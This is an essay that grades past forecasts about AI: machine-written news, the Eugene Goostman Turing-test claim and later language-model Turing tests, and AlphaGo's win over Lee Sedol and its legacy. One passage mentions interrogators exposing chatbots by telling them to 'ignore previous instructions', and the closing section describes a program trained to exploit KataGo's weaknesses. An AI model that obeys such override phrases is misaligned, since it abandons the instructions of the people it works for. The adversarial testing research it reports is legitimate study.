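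The gap comes from the difference in samples. Russell and colleagues looked at newspapers, most of which have editors, whereas Graphite included articles of any kind, among them those that companies publish to attract visitors from search engines. Timing does not explain the gap, since Graphite's figure had already reached 49.6 percent in early 2025. Definitions do not explain it either. Graphite counted only articles that were mostly machine-written, while the newspaper study also counted mixed ones, which should make Graphite's figure the lower of the two. Neither study weighted articles by readership. Graphite found in separate work that AI-generated articles largely fail to appear in Google's results, and it suspects that they get less traffic, which recalls Digiday's 62 views.

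Detector errors matter less than the choice of sample. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who introduced the detector Pangram, are among the newspaper study's authors. The study cites a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 human-written news articles. Graphite found a higher rate of 1.8 percent when it ran Pangram on web articles from before ChatGPT. Correcting for errors at that rate would lower the newspaper figure only to between 7 and 8 percent.

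Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) shows how much the result depends on which pages are counted. In a random sample of 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, more than a third did. The Next Web (2026) observed that most people were quoting the larger figure. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported a 2022 estimate by Europol, the European police agency, that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, far more than either Pew figure.

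### Language models took over the job

The growth in these counts came from language models. The share in Graphite's count rose to 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two. Russell and colleagues also followed ten reporters chosen for their use of AI, and found that the share of those reporters' articles containing AI text rose from about zero before 2023 to 40 percent in 2025.

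The detectors probably miss much of what Narrative Science sold, because people wrote the phrases in its templates. When Graphite measured false alarms, it treated all articles from before ChatGPT as human-written, although template software was already publishing by then. The studies therefore cannot show how much template news exists. But templates were more limited than language models, because engineers and meta-writers had to prepare the rules and wording for each new subject. The building-trade publisher spent months with Narrative Science fine-tuning the software for housing reports. A language model can write about housing, baseball or a film from a short request, without a table of figures.

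Newspapers now print AI-generated text on subjects that Digiday thought would resist automation. In the summer of 2025, AI text appeared in 4.5 percent of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7 percent of their news articles. This more flexible software is also less accurate. Templates can repeat errors in their data, such as a wrong score, but they can't invent claims. When Russell and colleagues (2026) added fact-checking to their study, they found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain invented claims.

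Hammond was right that machine writing would become common, but neither newspapers nor the wider web came near the number he forecast.

| Claim | Three years later | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hammond, in Lohr, 2011: a program will win a Pulitzer within five years | Not yet due | Wrong |
| Hammond, in Levy, 2012: computers will write over 90 percent of news within 15 years | Not yet due | Wrong |
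| Frankel, in Lohr, 2011: the software mostly writes what nobody else would | Right | Right |
| Etzioni, in Lohr, 2011: software is getting better at understanding and generating language | Right | Right |
| Digiday, about 2014: algorithms will struggle with stories about art and people | Right | Wrong |
| Packt, 2016: an algorithm will never win a Pulitzer | Too vague to grade | Too vague to grade |

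## The chatbot Eugene Goostman and the Turing test (2014)

A chatbot has to reply to whatever people type, so its weaknesses are easier to find than those of Narrative Science's report-writing software, which readers could not question. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence.

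### Turing's test and the 30 percent rule

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. He started from a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. He then put a machine in the man's place. In what became the standard version, the interrogator questions a human and a machine at the same time, and both try to seem human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human, meaning they choose wrongly about half the time.

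The figure of 30 percent comes from a different part of Turing's paper. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not the criterion for passing. But the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) stated as a rule that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30 percent of the time in five-minute conversations.

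### Ten judges out of thirty

The contest took place at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Thirty judges each tested five programs in turn, chatting with the program on one half of a split screen and a human on the other. According to HuffPost's *Don't Believe The So-Called Turing Test Breakthrough*, ten judges believed Goostman was the boy it claimed to be. Nine would have been exactly 30 percent, so the announcement depended on one judge. With so small a sample, the program's true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 19 to 51 percent.

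Judges had five minutes for both conversations, which HuffPost estimated left time for four to eight replies from the program. In a comment on Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* (2014), a reader who claimed to have been a judge confirmed that judges could ask anything they liked, but complained of delays built into the programs' replies and of confusion about the rules.

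Goostman may not have been the first program to pass 30 percent. According to Techdirt, another chatbot, Cleverbot, had convinced 59 percent of its judges three years earlier. Goostman came eighth in the 2011 Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges chat for 25 minutes before deciding.

### How the persona excused the errors

Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko, who had been developing the program since 2001, gave it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy who spoke English as a second language. Veselov said in the university's announcement that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything".

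Eugene Goostman chose its replies from a large prepared stock, largely by spotting words and patterns in the judge's message. If nothing fitted, it changed the subject, asked a question or made a joke. In a 2012 conversation that fooled a judge, it responded to a question about the last film it had seen by asking the judge's profession.

Longer conversations showed how the program worked. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) published a conversation in which he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there. The program replied that it had forgotten the exact number, and repeated that answer word for word when he later asked about marbles in boxes. When Kurzweil said he lived in the capital of the country that built the Great Wall, the program asked to hear more about "Capital", apparently reacting to the word alone.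 In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, and the program answered between two and four, perhaps three.

A bad reply is strong evidence against an adult English speaker, but weaker evidence against a bored teenager joking in a foreign language. Eugene's persona therefore made each bad reply less informative, and judges saw only a handful of replies. Kevin Warwick, the cybernetics professor who helped organise the contest, countered that Turing had never required the machine to pose as an adult or a native speaker. That is true, but HuffPost pointed out that by the same reasoning a program could pose as a three-year-old and reply only in baby talk.

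### The announcement and the replies

Warwick said in the announcement that the milestone would "go down in history as one of the most exciting" in artificial intelligence. The university first called Goostman a supercomputer, then corrected this to a computer program. By then the *Independent*, *Ars Technica* and *Computerworld* had called it a supercomputer in their headlines. Techdirt collected fifteen headlines that reported the pass as fact, including the *Washington Post*'s "A computer just passed the Turing Test in landmark trial". Veselov was much more modest. Aaronson quotes him as saying that the contest's conditions had made the task simpler and that there was "no scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise".

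Critics largely agreed about the program. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told HuffPost that it was "a tour de force of clever engineering" but a long way from genuine intelligence. In the *New Yorker* article *What Comes After the Turing Test?* he described it as an heir to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. He thought Goostman's success might encourage makers of video-game characters.

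Experts disagreed about the test. Marcus called it a measure of how easily people are fooled. In NPR's *Moving Beyond The Turing Test To Judge Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he said Goostman was "a small sign of progress", but not progress towards machines that understand us. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber had earlier objected to chatbot contests as a research method. He compared fooling ever more naive people with chatbots to pursuing powered flight by jumping higher and higher on a pogo stick, an analogy that Aaronson repeated.

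Kurzweil still considered the test the right measure of human-level intelligence, if its rules were stricter. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad also defended it, arguing in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* that a machine would really pass only if it could correspond like a human pen pal for a lifetime. Both took Goostman's win as evidence that the contest was too easy, while Marcus thought it showed that the test itself measured the wrong thing. A few commentators thought the critics were unfair. WNYC's *The Turing Test Is Not What You Think It Is* (2014) compared Goostman to an inferior football team that wins on penalties.

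Some critics also made forecasts about machine conversation in general, though a weak chatbot gave them little evidence for these. Marcus told NPR that he did not expect companions like the talking operating system in the film *Her* within 20 years, and that they might take 40 or 50. In The Conversation's *Is passing a Turing Test a true measure of artificial intelligence?*, the computer scientist Kevin Korb called every date before 2029 for achieving AI "just silly". He assumed that AI would require software modelled on the whole human brain, and thought 500 years a more reasonable estimate for that. Douglas Lenat, whose company Cycorp had spent decades entering common knowledge into a computer by hand, told HuffPost that intelligent machines were close but would be produced by massive stores of knowledge and by reasoning, "not by shallow chatbots".

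### Tests that were meant to be harder to cheat

Marcus proposed a "comprehension challenge", in which a program would watch any television episode or online video and answer questions about it, with no credit for jokes or changes of subject. One of his sample questions was why Walter White, the chemistry teacher turned drug maker in *Breaking Bad*, considered having another character killed.

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had already designed a simpler test with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. *Why Can't My Computer Understand Me?* (Marcus, 2013) recommended it as much harder to game than Turing's. Its questions, called Winograd schemas after the AI researcher Terry Winograd, come in pairs that differ by a word or two. A well-known pair begins with the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The program has to say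 what "it" refers to, which here is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so people rely on knowing that a container has to be larger than its contents. Levesque also wanted pairs that a program could not solve by counting how often words occur together.

The first public contest, held in New York in 2016, began with a qualifying round of 60 pronoun questions similar to Winograd pairs. The best program answered 58 percent correctly, while random guessing would have scored about 45 percent. No program did well enough to reach the round with true Winograd pairs.

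Three years later, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model on about 40,000 new questions of the same type (*WinoGrande*, 2019). It scored 90 percent on the original collection, a few points below people. They also filtered the new questions to remove those that a program could answer from word associations. On the remaining questions, their best model scored 79 percent, compared with 94 percent for people.

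The gap between 90 and 79 percent suggests that the original questions contained clues their writers had not noticed. But 79 percent, on questions chosen to be free of such clues, is still far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the models had learned something more useful than how to exploit clues. The result refuted the assumption that only a machine with human-like common sense could do well on the test. After this training, the model could choose between two meanings of a pronoun but could not discuss the things the questions described, such as suitcases. Researchers later argued about common sense using more open-ended questions, notably with GPT-3.

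### Language models in Turing's own test

The first convincing results in the standard test came in 2025, in experiments that Jones and Bergen (2026) later published in the journal *PNAS* as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator had up to five minutes to exchange messages with a human and an AI system on a split screen, then had to identify the human. Earlier studies had often shown interrogators only one witness at a time, which is easier for the machine because interrogators can't compare its replies directly with a person's.

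Some of the language models received only brief instructions and background information. Others were also told to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers included ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak program.

| System | Share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
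| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

With the persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the real people it competed against. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 did about as well as its human competitors on average, but students chose it in 45 percent of games and online workers in 65 percent. Goostman's 33 percent was closer to ELIZA's score than to either model's, although the comparison is rough because the judges and rules were different.

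Marcus was unimpressed by the early version of the study, arguing in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling untrained people for a few minutes does not show that a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. He also wrote that ChatGPT without a persona "gets beaten by ELIZA". That is true only of the older GPT-4o, which scored two points below ELIZA, a gap too small to be meaningful. GPT-4.5 without a persona scored higher than ELIZA, but the difference was not statistically significant.

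His stronger point is that the models, like Goostman, needed a persona. Goostman's persona covered for a program that could not answer simple questions, while GPT-4.5 could answer them and its persona kept it from sounding too knowledgeable and polished. Interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought no AI would be so rude. Only 12 percent of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning, while 61 percent included small talk. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, which is close to what Marcus had said in 2014.

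Jones and Bergen answered part of the objection about time with a third experiment, in which 205 online workers had to chat for the full 15 minutes. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent. People familiar with chatbots were no more accurate, but the researchers did not recruit experts or pay for correct answers. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried either.

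In May 2026 Finnish researchers ran a smaller test with 36 participants. They could ask anything, and they saw a person's and a model's answers to the same question. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the model passed. No test has lasted nearly as long as the lifelong pen-pal correspondence Harnad described. Brunet's *Identity from the Outside* (2026) found no published study in which judges spent weeks or months trying to detect an AI copy of a person.

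Rao (2026) reported the *PNAS* results in *The Week* under the headline *AI has passed the Turing test*, nearly the same words newspapers had used for Goostman in 2014, though this time the evidence was much better.

### The bet on 2029

In 2002, Kurzweil bet on his forecast against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, in a wager that runs to the end of 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. In June 2014, people congratulated Kurzweil on winning, but he told them it was too early.

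*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the bet's rules in full, and they are far stricter than Reading's. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours apiece, making 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans.

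The bet's first condition, that at least two of the three judges take the computer for a human, is weaker than it looks. If each judge independently has a probability p of doing so, the chance of meeting the condition is 3p² − 2p³, or 26 percent for a program that fools a third of judges, as Goostman did. The ranking and the length of the interviews make the bet much harder to win, since few of Goostman's jokes would still work after two hours of repetition.

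No published test has yet met these rules, so the bet remains open. The 15-minute results favour Kurzweil, but each interview in the bet lasts two hours. In September 2025, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on the prediction site Metaculus gave him an 85 percent chance.

Two of the other forecasts from 2014 have not expired either. Marcus's runs until 2034, but it already looks too pessimistic, because people in 2026 hold long spoken conversations with AI assistants on their phones. Korb's has two years left, but his reasoning was wrong, because language models passed the standard test without anyone modelling a whole brain. Lenat was right that capable machines would need a lot of knowledge, but they acquired it by training on text, and most people use them as chatbots.

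| Claim made in 2014, unless dated otherwise | Three years later | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warwick, for the University of Reading: Goostman passed Turing's test | Wrong | Wrong |
| Warwick: the milestone will go down in history as one of the most exciting in AI | Wrong | Wrong |
| Marcus, in HuffPost: Goostman is clever engineering, far from genuine intelligence | Right | Right |
| Marcus, in NPR: no companions like the one in *Her* within 20 years | Not yet due | Not yet due |
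| Korb, in The Conversation: dates before 2029 for achieving AI are "just silly" | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Lenat, in HuffPost: intelligent machines will rest on stored knowledge and reasoning, not on chatbots | Not yet due | Right in direction, wrong in method |
| Kurzweil, 2002: a machine will pass a strict Turing test by the end of 2029 | Not yet due | Not yet due |

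## AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go (2016)

A game of Go has a clear winner, unlike the test Eugene Goostman was said to have passed. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the game's history, 4–1 in a match in Seoul for a prize of $1 million.

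Experts had been guessing for years when a program would beat a top Go player, and after the match they argued about what AlphaGo's win meant. These two judgments should be graded separately, because predicting when a program will win at Go takes different knowledge from predicting what else its method can do.

### Guesses about the date

In 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said that Go might take a hundred years or longer. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* quotes the remark. Jonathan Schaeffer, who built game-playing programs at the University of Alberta, thought in about 2004 that it would not happen in his lifetime. He had changed his mind by 2014, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*

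Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, made a much bolder prediction in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007). He wrote that engineers could build a champion-level machine within ten years using Deep Blue's method of very fast search. He expected hardware a million times as fast as Deep Blue's to be possible by then. AlphaGo won within the ten years, but by a different method.

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists, celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth in June 2012, three years and nine months before Lee lost to AlphaGo. About 33 winners of its Turing Award, the field's highest honour, were due to attend. During a panel, a moderator asked for a show of hands on how long computers would need to win at Go, starting at 90 years and counting down in tens. A fair number of people chose ten years. When he asked who expected less than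 ten, one man stood alone and people laughed.

The vote is weaker evidence of bad judgment than it seems. "Ten years" could mean "about ten years" or "within ten years", and anyone who meant the second was right. Many people never raised a hand. Counting down from a high number also tends to push answers up. And just before the vote, Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, had told the audience that everyone but him had been wildly optimistic about chess around 1980. His own forecast had been 2011, 14 years too late. The laughter is probably more informative than the count, because it shows how odd a short forecast sounded to that audience.

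Levinovitz (2014), in *The Mystery of Go*, asked Rémi Coulom when a machine would beat a top professional without a handicap. Coulom had written Crazy Stone, a program that could beat a top professional when given four extra stones at the start. He said "I think maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought that even ten years might be too optimistic. Fan Hui lost to AlphaGo 17 months after the article appeared.

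By then the guess had become a consensus. When Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the win over Fan Hui, they wrote in *AlphaGo* that experts had expected such a win to take at least another ten years. But Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, knew of no rigorous attempt to ask them. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, and Bowling had said five years at most.

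David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, had a good record before Go. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and won. He later predicted that a program would first beat a reigning world chess champion in 1997. For Go, he predicted that this would happen in about 2035, and he explained why in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. A Go player has 361 possible first moves, against 20 in chess, and strong players say that a position has "better shape" without being able to explain what they mean. Levy concluded that programmers could not make rapid progress if experts could not tell them what to program. He had not allowed for a program that learned from the experts' moves without any explanation, and a month before the match in Seoul he wrote, "I was wrong".

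Lee Sedol expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. Youkyung Lee (2016), in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, reported that Lee Sedol rated AlphaGo's play against Fan Hui in October slightly below his own and thought the program had not had enough time to improve. He said the result would be hard to guess in a year or two. His opinion of the October games was reasonable, as Fan Hui was a much weaker player than Lee Sedol. But his forecast depended on how much DeepMind could improve the program in five months, which he had no way of knowing.

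### What the trend showed in 2012

Go programs' past rate of improvement was a better basis for forecasts than experts' intuitions. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected ratings of Go programs and found that the programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Roughly half of the gain came from faster hardware.

A stone here is a unit of strength. The weaker player in an uneven game may place extra stones before play begins, and one grade between strong amateurs, called a dan, corresponds to one such stone. In June 2012 the program Zen19 had a rating of about 5 dan on a popular Go server. The grades of professionals lie closer together, and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats the top professional grade as equal to 9 dan on the amateur scale. The rest is simple arithmetic:

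years to go = (top human level − program's level) / yearly gain = (9 − 5) / 1 = 4

Four years from June 2012 is June 2016, three months after the match.

A handicap game from March 2012 gives a check on the starting point. Zen, given four extra stones, beat one of the world's leading professionals. The four stones are an advantage of three and a half by computer-go.info's count, which puts the program at about 5.5 dan, though this is based on a single game. The ratings could be off by a stone or two in either direction. A gap of five stones gives 2017, and a gap of six with progress of only three quarters of a stone a year gives 2020. Even this pessimistic estimate is 15 years earlier than Levy's date.

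It is easy to pick a successful trend afterwards, but Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended this one in 2011 and arrived at 2015, a year before AlphaGo's win. Someone in 2012 might still reasonably have expected the trend to flatten, because Grace also found that each doubling of computing power added less strength than the one before. Progress did slow for a couple of years after 2012. Zen, the work of one or two people, seems to have needed about six years from 2012 to reach the level of the best humans. AlphaGo therefore arrived a decade earlier than people had guessed, but perhaps only two years earlier than a small team following the old trend.

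### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Articles about the match usually explained Go's difficulty for computers by the number of possible sequences of moves. Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, put this number at about 35⁸⁰ for chess (124 digits) and 250¹⁵⁰ for Go (360 digits). The computer scientist Michael Nielsen (2016) pointed out in his column *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that this does not explain why Go should be harder for computers than for people, who can't examine all the sequences either.

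The main obstacle for Go programs was judging positions. A chess program can start by counting a rook as five pawns and a bishop as three. Deep Blue's engineers refined this with more than 8,000 factors. For example, a rook lost value when a pawn of its own colour stood in front of it, but it lost less if the pawn could move aside by capturing. Nobody managed to write comparable rules for Go, where the value of a stone depends on which groups across the whole board will survive.

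From about 2006, programmers used Monte Carlo tree search to avoid the problem. The program takes a possible move, plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, and records which side won. It repeats this many thousands of times. If random play leads to a win 73 percent of the time after move A and 54 percent of the time after move B, A is probably better. The program runs most of its trials on the moves that are doing well, so it looks further ahead along promising lines. Programs using this method reached the level of strong amateurs, but progress stalled well short of the best professionals.

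AlphaGo added two neural networks to the search. The policy network proposes moves. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves from games between strong players, until it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time, compared with the previous record of 44 percent. Predicting people's moves would at best make it play like them, so DeepMind then improved it by reinforcement learning, in games between versions of the network. DeepMind also used games from self-play to train the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

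During a game the search combines the two. At each position it follows the move with the highest total of two numbers, which are the average result of that move so far and a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + N)

P is the probability that the policy network assigns to a move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose two moves have equal results so far, with P at 0.40 for one and 0.04 for the other. After nine trials, the first move's bonus has dropped to 0.40/(1 + 9) = 0.04, which equals the second move's bonus with no trials. The search therefore concentrates on moves a good player might consider, but tries an unlikely one when the obvious ones give poor results.

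AlphaGo scores each new position its search reaches. The version that DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2016 averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played from that position to the end. AlphaGo uses these scores to update the averages of the moves that led there, and when the search ends, it plays the move it has tried most.

Silver and Hassabis reported that AlphaGo, running on a single machine, lost only one of about 500 games against other leading programs. Much of its strength came from its neural networks. The policy network could beat strong programs even without search.

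In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move looked so strange that commentators took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place. In the fourth game, Lee found an unexpected move, after which AlphaGo misjudged the position and lost. Yudkowsky (2016) had argued after the second game, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, that a game against a superhuman player might look evenly matched to human observers until the machine won. He added a note admitting that the fourth game had at least partly invalidated this argument.

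### Computing power, staff and data

Between AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui and its match with Lee, Brundage argued that the program was impressive but a smaller advance than it looked, because DeepMind had put far more resources into it than anyone had put into a Go program before.

Hardware was the largest difference. At one event in November 2014, Go programs ran on laptops with two processor cores. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, the program's Elo rating ranged from around 2,200 to well over 3,000. A player rated 800 points above an opponent should win about 99 percent of games. The gap between AlphaGo on a large cluster and Crazy Stone on a small one therefore reflects both better programming and more spending on machines.

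DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, including experts in computer Go, while most rivals had one or two people. Other programmers were already adding neural networks to their programs. Facebook's darkforest, built by a very small team, had gained two or three grades within months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly called the underlying technology "very much continuous" with the work of the preceding years.

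The argument explains much of the surprise, but not all of it. AlphaGo still beat rival programs almost every time when it ran on one machine. Brundage had also said he would be more impressed if DeepMind could do without the human games, which it did in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero. This program started from random moves, learned only by playing itself, and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. It played on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, although training it took far more computing power.

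Brundage also drew a less reassuring conclusion from the hardware tests. If extra machines alone could take the same program from amateur to professional strength, the range of human ability was narrow, and programs could cross it quickly. In May 2017 an improved AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

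### One game or a general method

Oren Etzioni, who had praised Narrative Science's prose in 2011, was running the Allen Institute for AI by 2016. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still A Work In Progress*, Vanian (2016) reported that Etzioni thought AlphaGo's kind of AI would be difficult to apply elsewhere. He argued that Go is only a board game, while human language is far more complex. He also thought the program's makers deserved more of the credit because they had built the networks and chosen the data. "Machine learning is still 99% human work," he said.

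That autumn, in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Etzioni called such programs "narrow savants" and said none of them could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it as a ten-year-old could. He had better evidence than most critics. His institute had offered $50,000 for software that could pass a standard science test for 13- and 14-year-olds, and none of more than 780 teams had scored above 60 percent, even on the multiple-choice questions.

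Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, saw the win as one case of an old pattern. In *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016), he argued that machines will probably replace people in any well-defined task, because a device built for one purpose carries no unnecessary abilities. A hoe, for example, digs better than a hand but cannot hold a spear. Brown CS's *Michael Littman Comments On Google's AlphaGo Program In TechCrunch* (2016) reports that he also thought the same technology might work in self-driving cars.

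When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, called it "still an example of narrow AI" in ASU Now's *AI taught itself to beat us at our own game*. He noted that it needed unlimited practice in a perfect simulator. Go's rules make this possible because a computer can play out any game and determine with certainty who won, but few real-world tasks can be simulated this way.

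DeepMind made larger claims. Silver and Hassabis called their methods "general purpose" and hoped the methods would one day help with problems "from climate modelling to complex disease analysis". Before the match, Hassabis also said the program would soon help smartphones give people smarter assistance.

Some outsiders agreed that the method could be useful beyond Go. Francesca Rossi of IBM told Conn that the techniques seemed general enough to work outside games. Michael Nielsen argued that AlphaGo mattered more than Deep Blue because its makers had found a way to capture something like intuition. He expected neural networks to greatly expand the range of problems that computers could attack, but warned against concluding that general AI was near. He noted that "intuition" covers many abilities, and that networks might be good at some and useless at others. Tiny changes to a picture, for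 example, could fool an excellent image-recognition network.

Parts of the press went further. Fox Business' *Artificial Intelligence's "Holy Grail" Victory* said that handling knowledge people cannot put into words "opens up a vast number of new tasks to computers". John Langford, a researcher at Microsoft, collected bolder examples in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*. *Wired* had said that machines had conquered the last games, although they had yet to conquer poker or the computer game StarCraft II. According to Slashdot, a technology news site, "we don't need any big new breakthroughs to get to true AI". Langford feared that such promises would lead to disappointment. He doubted that the method would carry over even to other board games, because Monte Carlo search was known to work unusually well in Go.

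Most of these views were compatible. The sceptics were right about the system, since AlphaGo could play only Go, while Rossi's claim was about the method. As Brundage explained, DeepMind had a general approach to building narrow systems, which is different from a way to build general ones.

### What became of the method

In December 2017, less than two years after Langford expressed doubt about other board games, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. It relied on its network to score positions and no longer played out quick games to do so. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. However, DeepMind had to train separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, and each network could play only one of them.

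AlphaGo led to practical uses less directly than DeepMind's own history suggests. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) presents a series of later systems as products of AlphaGo's approach, but some inherited much more of it than others.

AlphaFold 2 is the most famous of them. In 2020 it predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024, and over three million researchers use its database. But AlphaFold involves no opponent, self-play or tree search. It learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already determined in laboratories. An academic group led from Columbia University confirmed this by rebuilding the system as OpenFold and matching its accuracy with the same kind of training. AlphaFold and AlphaGo both use deep learning, and both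 came from DeepMind, which had gained confidence and money from AlphaGo's success. DeepMind's hope about disease has largely come true, but through a different method from AlphaGo's.

AlphaProof has a much stronger claim. It writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line, and it combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. The computer check determines with certainty whether a proof is correct, just as the rules of Go determine who has won. In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped mark the answers, pointed out that people had translated the problems into the formal language and that some solutions took more than 60 hours, compared with the nine hours contestants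 have for all six problems.

A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, reached the gold standard. Hassabis says its approach was "inspired by AlphaGo", but Google has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how closely it follows AlphaGo's. The result also complicates Littman's comparison with the hoe. He has mostly been right about how specialised machines compare with people, but here a general model overtook a specialised one.

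AlphaGo's most important legacy is probably in reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese rival of DeepMind, described how it built one called R1. It gave a language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers. In one experiment this raised the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. DeepSeek also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo's but abandoned it, because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a Go position and the company could not train a good enough network to judge unfinished answers.

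Reinforcement learning spread widely, but the tree search that had guided AlphaGo's play did not. An IBM researcher had already used reinforcement learning through self-play to train a strong backgammon network in the early 1990s. AlphaGo's contribution was a spectacular demonstration that the method worked at scale. Reasoning models are trained in the same order as AlphaGo. They learn to predict human text and then improve by trial and error, just as AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves.

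The method has done best under the condition Kambhampati identified, where a computer can check the result, as with games, formal proofs and programs that must pass tests. He was also right that few everyday tasks are like this, but the ones that are turned out to be very valuable, and models trained on them can do much else. For some years, Etzioni was right that the method was hard to apply elsewhere. His challenge about reading was met sooner, by a different method. In 2019 his own institute's program Aristo, which relied heavily on language models, scored over 90 percent on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in a school science exam for the same age group.

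### Beating Go programs with strange moves

For several years after 2016, it seemed obvious that no human would beat a top Go program again. DeepMind retired AlphaGo, but volunteers built programs using the methods DeepMind had published. KataGo, the strongest freely available program, was far better than any human player.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It could play KataGo as many times as needed to search for mistakes. It eventually won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, though it played ordinary Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

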